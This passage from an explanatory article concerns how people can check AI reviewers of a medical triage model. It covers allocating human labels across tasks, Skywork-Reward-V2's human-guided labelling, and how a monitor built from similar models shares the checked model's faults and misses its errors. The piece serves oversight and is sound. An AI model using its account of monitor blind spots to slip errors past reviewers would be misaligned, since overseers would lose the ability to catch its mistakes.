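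If this is right, engineers may not need to train a sparse autoencoder, and set-up would take much less time. Repairs would not necessarily become easier, though. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons. Those neurons were readable but spread out, like the 55 gender features that Marks and colleagues had to switch off together.

### Checking the AI that checks the model

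As models grow, AI increasingly does the first review of outputs, training data and internal components, and people check some of its work. The expert then has to decide which of the AI's judgements to check.

The allocation rule from Ye and colleagues can help people estimate an average for each of several tasks. It gives each task labels in proportion to √(*wA*/*c*), where *w* is the task's importance, *A* its difficulty and *c* the cost of a label. The square root comes from diminishing returns, since after *n* labels, one more reduces a task's weighted error by about *wA*/*n*². The best allocation makes this reduction per unit of cost, *wA*/(*cn*²), the same for every task.

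Suppose an AI reviewer marks the triage model's recommendations as right or wrong, and the clinic wants to know the true error rate for older patients and for children. The physician can spend 40 hours checking random cases from both groups. In the survey that Ye and colleagues used, the hardest question had a difficulty of 0.239 and the easiest 0.024. If older patients are as hard as the first and children as easy as the second, the rule gives:

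| Situation | Older patients checked | Children checked |
|---|---|---|
| Equal importance, five minutes per check | 364 | 116 |
| Accuracy for children matters four times as much | 294 | 186 |
| As above, and each older patient takes ten minutes | 166 | 148 |

In the first situation, one group is ten times as difficult as the other but gets only about three times as many checks, because checks are allocated in proportion to the square root of difficulty. The total expected error is 21% lower than with 240 checks in each group.

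The difficulty of each task is unknown at the start, so the method estimates it from the labels as they arrive. It assigns the next label to the task where that label could plausibly help most for its cost. In simulated tasks, it matched the accuracy of an even split with up to 22.7% fewer labels, a much larger saving than in the real survey. These savings apply to estimation, so they would help the clinic learn how often its model or its AI reviewer is wrong. Ye and colleagues did not test whether dividing labels this way would correct a model better.

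*Skywork-Reward-V2* does use human labels to improve a model, by letting them guide a much larger amount of AI labelling:

1. People check some preference pairs carefully. They may consult search engines and AI assistants, but must make the final decision themselves.
2. Engineers train a reward model on pairs labelled by AI and test it on the pairs labelled by people.
3. Software looks for new pairs that resemble the ones the reward model got wrong or was unsure about.
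4. Several language models label the new pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in front of them as examples, and the developers combine their answers.

The number of new pairs depends on *p*, the probability the reward model gives the answer people preferred. If the reward model chose the wrong answer, the software retrieves eight similar pairs. Otherwise it retrieves 8 × (1 − *p*), rounded up, which is four pairs when *p* is 60% and one when *p* is 90%. A human label therefore has the most effect where the model is weakest, and the software can find confident mistakes that uncertainty sampling would miss.

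Human labelling ended after eight rounds and about a million pairs. AI models then checked and filtered tens of millions more, helped by a second reward model trained only on human-verified data. This checking seems essential, since 12 million unchecked pairs had brought almost no improvement. In the clinic, the physician's judgements might likewise serve as examples and as a test for an AI that reviews the rest.

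### Errors that the reviewer shares

An AI reviewer can miss an error because it would make the same one. If it learned from the same hospital's records as the triage model, it would approve of sending the 82-year-old to the front. The problem could also arise outside medicine, since AI developers often build the monitors for their internal agents from their own models, according to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026).

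Even a modest overlap between the triage model's faults and the reviewer's can leave many more errors uncaught. Suppose the triage model makes 1,200 errors among 24,000 patients, and the reviewer catches 80% of them with no false alarms, leaving 240. If the reviewer shares the fault behind half the errors, it misses all 600 of those and 120 of the others, leaving 720. A physician who reads only the flagged cases would see none of the 720 and might conclude that the reviewer was doing well.

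One solution is to choose a reviewer that learned from different data, but this can be difficult. *Skywork-Reward-V2* found that 16 of the top 20 reward models on one benchmark came directly or indirectly from the same base model or had very similar training data. Agreement among several such models is weak evidence that they are right. The Skywork team's reward model trained only on human-verified pairs gives a more independent check, although its labellers could consult AI assistants and might have picked up some of the assistants' mistakes.

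Reading a model's internal activity may expose a fault that doesn't show in its answers, but the software that does the reading isn't fully independent of the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start both parts of a natural language autoencoder as copies of the model under study. If that model treats old age and medical urgency as nearly the same thing, the autoencoder's description of its activity might too.

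Random human checks avoid the problem because they don't rely on an AI to choose the cases. In the example with 720 missed errors, about 3% of the cases that the reviewer passed are wrong. If the physician checks 100 of the passed cases at random, which takes a little over eight hours, there is a 96% chance that the sample includes at least one error. Ye and colleagues' method has the same safeguard, because people label random cases within each task.

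As the model improves, the physician has to do many more of these checks to see an error. If only one passed case in 1,000 is wrong, the physician needs about 3,000 checks for a 95% chance of seeing one. At five minutes each, that would take 250 hours, even if the physician recognised every error.
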